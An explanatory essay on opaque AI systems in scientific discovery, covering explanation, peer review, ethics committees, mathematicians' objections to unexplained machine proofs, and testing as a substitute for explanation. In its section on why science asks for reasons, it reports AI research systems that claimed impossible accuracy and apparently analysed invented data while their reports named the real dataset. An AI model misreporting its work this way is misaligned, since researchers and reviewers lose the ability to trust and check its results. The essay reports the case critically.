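# Opaque AI in scientific discovery: explanation, peer review and research ethics oversight

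## Opaque models and the reasons science asks for

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it got from its input to its output. This matters in science because researchers now use AI systems to propose hypotheses, design molecules, write papers and prove theorems, and many of these systems produce results without reasons that a person can check. Scientists ordinarily publish a finding with the reasons for believing it. Journals ask reviewers to judge those reasons, and the committees that approve research on people ask for them before a study begins. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what should happen when the reasons are missing. Some want people to understand a result before anyone relies on it, some would accept thorough testing instead, and others care mostly about who is accountable for the result and what records exist.

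A search for antibiotics shows the difficulty on a small scale. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and recorded which ones stopped it growing. They trained a neural network on those results and used it to score a library of 6,111 compounds already investigated as treatments for human diseases. They then tested the 99 top-scoring molecules that were not in the training data, and 51 stopped the bacteria growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-scoring. One of the 51, a compound once studied for diabetes that the team renamed halicin, later cleared infections in mice.

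Halicin was 89th in the ranking. The researchers picked it out themselves because it was already in preclinical study, looked unlike the training molecules and had low predicted toxicity, according to a second network. Nobody can say why it ranked 89th. Five other models that the team ran for comparison placed it anywhere from 61st to 1,987th. Felix Wong, who worked on a later antibiotic study, told MIT News that with such models "no one really knows what's going on underneath the hood."

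The network had no information about how any molecule worked, so the team studied halicin's mechanism in the laboratory. They tried for 30 days to breed resistant bacteria and got none, then measured how gene activity changed under treatment. Further experiments suggested that halicin collapses the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane that helps to power the cell. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of the field, calls halicin a "black-box" discovery that lacked a mechanistic explanation. That is a fair description of the network's ranking, because the experiments did not show why halicin scored highly, but Stokes and colleagues went some way towards explaining how the drug kills bacteria.

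### Why a trained network gives no reasons

A programmer who writes a rule by hand can point to it afterwards, and a chemist can dispute it. An invented example is "If the molecule contains a nitro group and weighs less than 300 daltons, mark it as active." A neural network contains no such written rule. It is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. People choose the form of the formula, and a training program fits the parameters to data.

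The antibiotic network takes as input a molecule represented as a graph of atoms and bonds. It computes numbers for each bond from the atoms and bonds next to it, and repeats this step so that the numbers reflect larger and larger pieces of the molecule. It then combines the numbers into one list for the whole molecule, adds some standard chemical measurements, and uses the result to compute the probability that the molecule will stop *E. coli* growing.

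Write p_i = f(x_i; θ) for the probability that the network gives to molecule x_i, where θ stands for all the parameters together, and let y_i be 1 if the molecule worked in the laboratory and 0 if it did not. A common measure of error for such a task is

L(θ) = −Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ],

which is large when the network gives a low probability to a molecule that worked, or a high one to a molecule that failed. The training program calculates how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shifts them all a little in the direction that reduces the error: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. It does this many times over. Nothing in the procedure requires any parameter to correspond to something in chemistry.

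Training produces a list of parameters. Anyone who has the file can print it and retrace every multiplication that led to halicin's score, but the arithmetic doesn't give a reason for the score. The effect of one feature of a molecule depends on which other features are present, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 input features, there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, attribute this difficulty to size, since the parameters far outnumber what a person can hold in short-term memory. Simpler models run into the same limit. A decision tree, a chain of if-then questions learned from data, is easy to read with five branches, but one with a million is too large to follow.

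### What opacity means, and how it differs from secrecy

Philosophers had described this condition before neural networks became common in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2008) wrote about computer simulations, such as those that calculate how a fluid behaves from equations nobody can solve on paper. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that bear on whether its output deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X could never know all of them, given the kind of being X is. He argued that most simulations are essentially opaque to people because they run too fast and involve too many steps for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

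The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a moment. Humphreys noted that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation. Not every unknown detail counts toward opacity. One mathematician may need a certain step in a proof to be convinced, while another finds it too trivial to write down. Philosophers have long disagreed over how much users of a scientific instrument must know about its workings to trust the picture it produces. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts of this type focus too much on the person's limits, when some opacity has other sources.

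In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) defines opacity with current AI in mind. A process is opaque if the person who must decide, or who bears responsibility, cannot survey the steps from input to output in good time. On this reading, a calculation that specialists could reconstruct in a year is still opaque to a committee that votes next week. This seems the more useful test for scientific institutions, since reviewers and committees always work to deadlines.

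Hatherley and colleagues use two narrower terms for opacity, taken from the computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard. A model has *training opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot explain how the training data produced its parameters. It has *inference opacity* when they cannot explain why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. Halicin's unexplained rank is a case of inference opacity. The model also has training opacity, because nobody can trace a given parameter back through the 2,335 laboratory results. This is partly because small changes in the data, even in the order of presentation, can alter the resulting model. A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. For example, a spam filter might store how often each of a million words appeared in past spam. Anyone could check where each number came from but still lose track of how thousands of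 them combine to classify a long message.

A company that keeps its model's parameters or training data secret could disclose them, whether by choice or because a law or contract required it. Hatherley and colleagues list such intentional concealment as one source of opacity, alongside the user's technical illiteracy and the model's size or complexity. Disclosure addresses concealment, and training or a good adviser addresses illiteracy, but neither does much about complexity. Stokes and colleagues published their training molecules, their rankings and a description of their network, but this did not explain why the model ranked halicin where it did. A scientist who uses a commercial language model over the internet often faces both concealment and complexity, and may mistake the company's secrecy for the whole problem.

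### Opaque processes and illegible results

Whether people can understand a system's output is a separate question from how the system reached it, and is usually called *legibility*. The Asimov Press essay *The Legibility Problem* is less concerned with seeing inside neural networks than with whether anyone will understand what they produce.

An opaque process can produce a result that people can understand. Robin, built by the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, is an "AI scientist", a system built on language models that carries out several stages of research. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Robin searched the literature and identified a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, then proposed experiments to test it. Nobody can follow the billions of operations behind that choice, but any biologist can read, doubt and test the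 hypothesis that the drug may help with the disease. The reverse can happen with a computer-checked mathematical proof, where readers can inspect every line and still not see why the theorem is true.

Legibility comes in degrees, and science has long accepted results that are only partly legible. Asimov Press points out that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, yet researchers still do not fully understand how it works. They do have a long record of how people developed it, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. The history of a result can therefore be well known even when its mechanism is not. Halicin is closer to the opposite case, because its mechanism is better understood than the way it was found.

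### What reasons do in science

Scientists ask for reasons partly so that they can find mistakes. If a paper sets out its data, method and inference, a critic who doubts the conclusion can look for the faulty step. An output without reasons gives the critic no steps to check, and a false account of how the work was done is worse. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave two research systems a dataset to which they had deliberately added noise, so that a perfect score was impossible. Undark reports that one system reported 95 and sometimes 100 per cent accuracy. Both seem at times to have run their analyses on invented data while their final reports named the original dataset. The impossible score showed that something had gone wrong, but the researchers needed to know what the systems had actually done to find the cause.

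Reasons also help people judge where a result will stop holding. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can estimate the load that would bring it down. Stokes and colleagues warn that their model becomes less accurate as new molecules differ more from the training set. When they applied a retrained version to a library of 9,997 rather different compounds, no score rose above about 0.37, and none of the 300 molecules they tested worked. Here the low scores matched the results. A high score for an unfamiliar molecule is harder to interpret, because a chemist who doesn't know the reason for it cannot tell whether the pattern in the training data still applies.

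Scientists in other laboratories also need a finding's rationale, which they can apply to new problems. A chemist who knows which part of a molecule matters can alter the rest to design a better drug. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, began from the complaint that searches of this type usually rely on black-box models and yield no chemical insight. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), a philosophical preprint, draws on Gilbert Ryle's idea of "knowledge how", such as a cyclist's knowledge of how to balance. It argues that deep networks produce knowledge how but, because they are opaque, do not in general produce knowledge that comes with a rationale.

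### What reasons do in research ethics

Research on people adds further demands. Before the first participant enrols, someone has to estimate the risk from evidence such as what the drug did in animals, what happened in similar studies, and which patients are likely to react badly. Participants have to consent, so they need to hear in plain language what will happen to them, why, and what might go wrong. If a participant comes to harm, the investigators have to explain the choices that led to it. "The model recommended it" is a weak answer to a participant at any of these points, and it is weaker if the model set a patient's dose than if it chose which compound to test in a dish.

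The nearest parallel is in clinical ethics, where Hatherley and colleagues report three problems that Maya Krishnan identified for doctors who use black-box systems. A doctor who cannot understand a recommendation may have no justification for accepting it, may fail to notice that bias or a spurious pattern produced it, and has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. Hatherley and colleagues add that the first problem has partial answers that don't require an explanation, since a good record of reliability can help justify accepting or overriding an output. The parallel is imperfect because doctors treat patients for the patients' own benefit, while researchers expose participants to risk largely for the benefit of others, which arguably raises the standard of justification.

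### Reviewers, committees and AI scientist systems

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists. They receive the paper, usually some supplementary material, and sometimes the data and code. They seldom see the laboratory or the full record of the research, and they rarely repeat the work. They judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the claims matter, then advise the editor, who makes the decision, to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it.

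An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in many other countries, does its main work before a study starts. It receives the research plan, consent form and recruitment material, and for a new drug, the results of earlier laboratory and animal work. It weighs the risks against the expected benefits, checks consent and the fair selection of participants, and decides whether the study may go ahead, with or without changes. Many countries set the criteria in law. Because the committee has to judge events that have not happened yet, it relies more heavily on the reasons it has than a peer reviewer, who can ask for another experiment on an existing result when a reason is missing.

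AI scientist systems complicate the work of both bodies. The antibiotic network did one job, and people chose its training data, set its thresholds and selected from its list. An AI scientist system makes some of those choices itself. Besides Robin, Undark describes Kosmos, also from FutureHouse, The AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and Carl from the Autoscience Institute. Their makers say they can review literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and analyse data with varying degrees of autonomy. Much of what they produce along the way is text and code that a person can read, but the reasons the underlying language models chose one hypothesis over another, or dropped an awkward result, are as opaque as the reasons for halicin's rank. Carl's makers submitted four of its papers, written with varying amounts of human help, to a double-blind review for an artificial intelligence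 conference. The reviewers accepted three, not knowing that an AI system had written them.

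## The view that results must be understood

Some scientists and mathematicians hold that a correct result does not fulfil the purpose of science if nobody understands it. Most of them would accept a hypothesis like Robin's, which biologists can read and test. They object mainly to a proof that no mathematician can explain or an instrument that no physicist can, even if it passes every check. Mathematicians have argued the case most fully, because in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

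### A test for understanding

In 2005, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a definition of understanding based on what scientists can do. Some philosophers in the early twentieth century had set understanding aside, roughly because it can sound like a private feeling, which would be a poor thing to demand of science. Under the 2005 definition, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. Someone who can only run a simulation of the can may get a more accurate figure, but does not meet the definition. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) makes this definition central to its account of AI in research.

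Terence Tao, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006, has proposed a similar standard for proofs. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), he told the meeting that the right measure is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions." He calls the work needed to meet this standard "proof digestion": streamlining a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to earlier and future work. An audience can check whether a speaker passes Tao's test, and the speaker doesn't need to hold every step in mind.

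### Solved problems as a proxy

In September 2026, Tao published a declaration signed by him and 24 other Fields medallists (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that it came out three days after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI systems can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark.

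The medallists argue that solving a famous problem generally used to take new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A company can now reach a solution without the new ideas or the years of discussion and simplification, and the medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

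A toy model separates two claims in this argument. Let e be the effort that mathematicians put into problems, and suppose that each unit of effort yields a solved problems and b units of understanding. Let m be the number of problems that machines solve without anyone learning from the solutions. The totals for solved problems, S, and understanding, U, are then

S = ae + m and U = be.

While m is zero, S and U rise and fall together, so counting solutions is a fair measure of progress. When m is large, S can grow while U stays the same. The medallists also warn of harm, which in the model means that U falls. For that to happen, people must put in less effort or learn less from it, perhaps because students avoid problems that a machine might soon solve. This is a prediction about behaviour, and the medallists give no measurements to support it. The model is also too pessimistic in one respect,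 since mathematicians can learn from a machine's solution if they study it.

The medallists' other premise is that ideas need people to carry them on. They write that the "human transmission chain" would break without mathematicians willing to develop AI-conceived ideas and fit them into the rest of the subject. An archived proof cannot show a graduate student which of its steps matter or suggest a thesis topic. The Stanford Daily reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a related point at the Stanford meeting, saying that people might outsource thinking within a few years but would still have to understand things for themselves.

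Tao developed the argument in a lecture titled "Math 2.0" at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October. According to The Indian Express, he argued that chasing solutions for their own sake, which he called "blind optimization", now damages the subject in the long run. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the destination. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and that reaching the solution too quickly may stop people from trying other approaches. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he had earlier said that slow human proofs give researchers expertise, new directions and a record of instructive dead ends.

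Gowers (2026), a mathematician who refused to sign the declaration, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that at about age 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, part of which is that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and looked at the gaps between them, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He found by experiment that taking gaps repeatedly between nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (1 × 2 × … × n). He never turned this into a proof of the theorem, but he understood the topic much better for it when teachers later covered it. If someone had shown him a finished proof at 11, he would probably have learned only that the theorem was true.

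Chess gives some reason to doubt the gloomier prediction. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* points out that more people play chess now than ever, years after computers became unbeatable, and that top players study with chess programs. However, chess players can hold tournaments for humans only, while mathematicians win jobs and prizes largely by being first to prove something. If a machine proves it first, they lose that reward, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

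Sixteen researchers from 15 universities had made a broader case in June in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026; Leiden University, 2026). They write that people value a proof for its certainty and for showing why its conclusion is true. Alongside theorems, they count understanding and judgment as products of mathematics, because experts need them to use existing results well and to decide what to ask next. They warn that researchers may start to choose questions because machines can handle them, and that automation may permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field.

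The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, suggests that professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in proofs that automated tools produce. Under such a rule, mathematicians could still publish a proof that a machine found, as long as someone had understood its argument.

### Physics without physicists' understanding

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, has encountered the problem in his own research, which uses AI programs to design physics experiments. Krenn and Champion ask readers to imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would revolutionise technology, but they say it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to understand how it made its predictions.

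Two of Krenn's projects show the difference between understanding an AI's result and only verifying it. In 2021, his group introduced Theseus, a program that represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and prunes each solution to a simple form. One solution showed how to produce a kind of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, in systems with two possible states. The researchers saw at once why it worked and could extend the idea to systems with more states. Krenn and two colleagues later used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. They obtained more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. People can calculate by hand or with ordinary software that the designs work, but after half a year of study the team still could not say why.

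Krenn put the objection more strongly to the science journalist Grace Huckins, whose book *The Prediction Revolution* was excerpted in MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to a summary by 72news.ru, he expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this completely unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. The excerpt calls this future a "dystopia of future science" (quoted in Newsroom America, 2026). Krenn does not think it is inevitable, and hopes other AI systems could break the solutions into pieces that people can learn.

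An engineer who needs a better detector may not share Krenn's idea of what physics is for, but the comparison between his projects gives a more practical reason to want results understood. Krenn's group could apply the Theseus solution to a new problem, but had no general idea to take from the detector designs. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an earlier example of the same benefit. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four short equations. These implied waves that nobody had yet detected, which later made radio possible. The essay claims that a system trained on the measurements of the day might have predicted them perfectly and never found radio. Nobody can test that claim, and an AI system that also proposed experiments might have done better. Still, a short theory gives people ideas they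 can use beyond the data that led to it.

### Discoveries that nobody can use

*The Legibility Problem*, published by Asimov Press, raises the concern that useful AI discoveries could sit unused. A finding does no one any good until people in laboratories, clinics and regulatory agencies turn it into a treatment, a material or a policy. AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not match human ones, or in forms suited to other AI systems. They may also produce far more findings than any institution can read, so that useful ones go unnoticed. The essay recommends new archives for AI-generated findings and separate systems to explain them.

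People can use a discovery without fully knowing why it works, so the essay goes too far in claiming that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." Doctors prescribe metformin, the essay's own example, without a full account of how it works, and chess players copy computer moves that they cannot explain. People do need to know what a discovery is and how to use it, as when a chemist is given a molecule's structure or a doctor is given a dose. The risk that discoveries go unused is more serious when nobody can tell what an AI system has found, or which of a million findings deserves a trial.

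### Illusions of understanding

These arguments hold only if scientists notice when they don't understand something. Krenn's team noticed because they spent six months trying and failing to explain the detector designs. A team in more of a hurry might not have tried. The Oxford astrophysicist Heloise Stevance describes the temptation to use AI to apply a complex method that only looks as if it works. In *Computers can help us to do science*, she argues that a scientist who sees something work should ask why, and then try to make it fail. She warns of "intellectual debt", the specialised knowledge people need to understand all the caveats of a method. She recommends using the simplest tool that does the job, so that colleagues have less to catch up on.

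In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. A researcher may mistake a model's accuracy for her own deep understanding of the process it models. She may think she is exploring every plausible hypothesis when she is considering only those the tool can test. She may also treat the tool as having no standpoint, although it reflects its builders' choices and the data they used. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, the questions and methods that suit those tools may crowd out others, and few people will notice. Messeri and Crockett describe the result as a science that produces more but understands less.

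Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier research about how people misjudge their own knowledge, not on an experiment with scientists using AI. That research is evidence of a real risk, but it does not show how common the illusions are in laboratories. It also strengthens the case for Tao's test, since a scientist who only thinks she understands a result will struggle to answer the audience's questions.

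### Replies to the argument

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he did not sign, because he rejects the premise that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He says mathematicians range from those who mainly want to understand, and see problems as a way to do so, to those who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means. Gowers thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong.

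This weakens the declaration as a statement of what mathematics is for. An unexplained proof still gives a committed problem-solver the answer, though not the satisfaction of finding it. The worry about the community as a whole is less affected, and Gowers suspects this is the signatories' main concern. He appears to share it. According to OKDIARIO's *Los matemáticos avisan*, he foresees enormous mathematical progress that the community cannot cope with, leaving an archive of nearly forgotten results. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt is more hopeful and imagines that a huge library of proofs and guides would give people new questions to pursue.

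Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later accepted computer-assisted proofs. Their classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. They also routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. Nguyen concludes that building on formally verified machine proofs would expand the mathematical toolkit.

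Nguyen is right that no single person has to understand everything. But a mathematician who relies on a theorem she doesn't understand can usually find someone who does, and the people who wrote the many parts of the classification could each explain their own. Nguyen's examples show that a community can divide the work of understanding among its members. They are much weaker evidence that it can manage when no one understands a result, which is the case the medallists fear.

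Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich who wrote the other response, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds them evasive about their own profession. He writes that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, likewise says that over the past century the profession came to value proofs above the understanding behind them. If Doğan is right, companies did not create the proxy problem, and mathematicians could ease it by giving more credit for explanation.

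Noah Smith raises a harder objection in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*. Human science looks for patterns that people can compress into a short formula and pass on, but Smith sees no reason why every useful pattern in nature should be that simple. Language may be an example, because engineers built systems that use it well without writing down simple laws for how it works. If materials science or biology contains similar patterns, requiring scientists to understand every result would keep them from using some true and valuable ones. The medallists' argument does not resolve this objection, because it concerns a subject in which people have usually found the reasons eventually.

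If regulators had applied such a rule to metformin and required a complete explanation of how it works, millions of people with diabetes would have gone without a drug that helps them. Asimov Press replies that AI discoveries may arrive without the long history of experiments behind metformin. That is a fair warning about a molecule that a model has just proposed, but researchers can run animal studies and clinical trials on it too, and the difference from metformin is then much smaller.

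### Whether an unexplained result is knowledge

Some people suggest that a result nobody understands may not count as established. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, asked The Indian Express whether a theorem that someone "proves in the woods", and that nobody can understand, counts as proven. The cases here don't support so strong a view. Krenn's team can know what the detector designs should do, because the calculations don't depend on the program that found the designs. Doctors know that metformin works. If people had to understand a theorem to know it, mathematicians would not know much of what they rely on every day.

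The medallists' argument does not depend on the stronger claim either. They object that people can now reach correct solutions without the understanding that used to come with them. That makes a solution less valuable than it used to be, even if it is correct.

How much a missing explanation matters depends on what people want to do with the result. An engineer who builds one of Krenn's detectors exactly as designed, and finds that it performs as calculated, loses little by not knowing why. An engineer who has to adapt the design to a different site loses more, and may have to run the program again. A doctor can rely on trial results for patients like those in the trial, but less so for a patient with an unusual condition. An unexplained design is of very little use to a student who wants to learn how to do physics. These differences favour rules like the one in the Leiden Declaration, which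 would require an explanation for publishing a result but not for believing it.

The stronger claim is more plausible when nobody can state the result. Suppose a network predicts very accurately which alloys will resist corrosion, using a pattern no one can put into words. Engineers can know that its predictions have been reliable and choose alloys accordingly. But they do not know the pattern, and it would be odd to say that metallurgists had discovered it. The engineers' knowledge of the network's reliability depends entirely on which alloys they have tested and how well they tested them.

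## The view that testing can replace explanation

An engineer who chooses alloys with an opaque neural network can still leave samples in salt water and see which ones corrode. Some philosophers think that tests like this can provide most of what scientists expect from an explanation. The more cautious want independent evidence for each finding, while others would rely on a system's outputs without it once the system had a good enough record.

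In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede takes the cautious position. He relies on a distinction that philosophers have drawn since at least Hans Reichenbach in 1938, between the *context of discovery*, which covers how scientists arrive at an idea, and the *context of justification*, which covers their reasons for accepting it. If a chemist gets the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, her dreams need not be reliable, because her colleagues will judge the structure by experiment. Duede argues that an opaque network can likewise suggest what to investigate, and that its opacity does no harm as long as researchers then justify the finding by separate means.

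On his account, opacity becomes a problem when researchers treat the network's output as a finding in its own right. The reasons for the finding would then lie inside the network, where nobody can evaluate them. The search for halicin mostly avoided this problem, because the evidence that halicin kills bacteria came from the laboratory.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's first case comes from pure mathematics. Mathematicians describe knots with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same when someone bends or stretches a knot without cutting it. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. Mathematicians had thought the two kinds might be connected, but their ideas about how were too vague to prove.

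In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature, σ, from a knot's geometric invariants. On knots held back from training it was right about 78 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 25 per cent. This was good evidence that some connection existed. To find out which inputs mattered, the team calculated for each geometric invariant x_i how strongly the network's error L responded to a small change in it, averaged over all the training examples:

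r_i = average of |∂L/∂x_i|.

Three quantities stood out. They were the real and imaginary parts of one complex number, μ, and a further number, λ, which together describe part of the geometry around the knot. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, slope(K) = Re(λ/μ), where Re means the real part, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They then used a computer to construct awkward cases, found some that broke the guess, and refined it into a theorem. For every knot K of a large class called hyperbolic knots,

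|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³,

where c is a fixed constant, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) is roughly a measure of how narrow that space becomes. Twice the signature can therefore never be further from the slope than the right-hand side allows.

The theorem's proof does not use the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network's 78 per cent accuracy had been a fluke. A critic might reply that the r_i values partly explain the network, so it wasn't fully opaque. Duede answers that the team already knew what every input meant, and could have found the useful ones more slowly by trying different combinations. That seems right, because such a search would need only the network's accuracy.

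### The aftershock study

His second case, a 2018 study by Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google, has a more awkward history. The team wanted to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake, so they divided the surrounding ground into cells. For each cell, they gave a network 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there, and the network returned the probability of at least one aftershock within a year.

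The researchers scored these forecasts by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks ranks above a randomly chosen cell without them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.85, while Coulomb failure stress, the usual physical measure of whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping, scored 0.58.

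DeVries and colleagues then compared the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities. They report in their abstract, reproduced in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Deep learning of aftershock patterns*, that three simple measures of stress each explained more than 98 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions. Duede concludes that geophysicists learned from the network how much better their theory could be, and were led to quantities they had not considered relevant. The geophysicists could then justify a better theory in the normal way, by its fit with physics and its predictions.

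However, some of the same researchers had already considered those quantities. In *What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?* (2017), Meade, DeVries and colleagues compared 38 measures of stress directly with aftershock records. They found that maximum shear stress, one of the three quantities, was among the best predictors and that Coulomb stress was a poor one.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, went on to show how little the network had added. It had 13,451 parameters. They replaced it with a formula that had two, β₀ and β₁:

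Pr(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)]),

where x is a single measure of the stress in a cell. It also scored 0.85. A version with three parameters, based on the cell's distance from the rupture and how far the fault had slipped on average, scored 0.86. All three models had the same weakness. When they gave a cell a probability of at least one half, it had an aftershock only 5.4 per cent of the time. An AUC of 0.85 can look impressive even when most of the alarms are false, because cells with aftershocks are rare.

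*Nature*, which had published the original study, printed their reply in October as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019). According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Brendan Meade, the study's senior author, answered that a simpler model's ability to approximate the network was "a core result of our paper". That is a fair defence of the paper's conclusion, but it does not explain why the network was needed. Mignan (2019) argues in *Forecasting aftershocks* that it was not. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks cluster near the rupture and thin out with distance, and a pattern that simple does not require six layers of artificial neurons.

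Synced also reports that the data scientist Rajiv Shah questioned the test itself. The network had scored higher on its test data than on its training data, which is unusual, and he took this as a sign of *leakage*, where information from the test gets into the training. DeVries and Meade said his concerns had no scientific foundation, and *Nature* declined to issue a correction. Anyone who wants testing to replace explanation has to take such complaints seriously, because a model can do very well on a leaky test and fail on new earthquakes.

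The physical finding has held up better than the case for the network. Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, used 289 reconstructions of how faults had slipped. Simple stress measures again did better than the classic Coulomb calculation, and they also beat Mignan and Broccardo's formula based on distance and slip. Duede's general point still holds, because the evidence for these measures comes from tests that don't involve the network. The example is much weaker support for his claim that opaque models lead scientists to ideas they would otherwise have missed.

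### What a positive test is worth

The knot theorem supports Duede's view particularly well, because a correct proof establishes the theorem wherever the idea came from. Laboratory tests, however, are sometimes wrong, so the value of a positive result depends partly on where the suggestion came from.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the compounds a model picks are active against a bacterium, compared with 0.3 per cent of compounds chosen at random. A laboratory test, or assay, gives a positive result for 90 per cent of active compounds (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 95 per cent of inactive ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 of the model's picks, 180 of the 200 active compounds and 40 of the 800 inactive ones test positive. A pick that tests positive therefore has an 82 per cent chance of being active (180 in 220).

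Among 10,000 random compounds, 30 are active, and 27 of them test positive. About 499 of the 9,970 inactive compounds also test positive, so a random compound that tests positive has about a 5 per cent chance of being active.

A second assay changes both figures. In terms of odds, each independent positive result multiplies the odds that a compound is active by the same number:

odds after n positives = starting odds × (0.90 / 0.05)ⁿ = starting odds × 18ⁿ.

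After two positive results, the model's pick has a 99 per cent chance of being active, while the random compound has a 49 per cent chance. A third positive result would raise the random compound's chance to about 95 per cent.

A chemist who stops after one positive assay therefore relies on the model for part of her justification, even if she thinks of it only as a source of suggestions. She needs to know how often its earlier picks turned out to be active, though not how it works. If she keeps testing, the model's record matters less and less, and Duede's separation becomes a good approximation. Where each experiment takes a year or costs millions, researchers may stop long before that point.

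The calculation also assumes that the assays fail independently. Some compounds give a false positive every time in the same assay, for example because they glow at the wavelength the instrument reads. If all false positives arose this way, the random compound's chance of being active would stay at about 5 per cent however many times the assay was repeated and came up positive. Chemists need a second assay that fails in different ways, and to design one they have to understand their assays, even if nobody understands the model.

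### Unexplained treatments in medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives more weight to a system's record than Duede does. In a 2019 essay on medical AI, he argued that doctors should judge a system mainly by careful tests of its accuracy, because medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain how it works.

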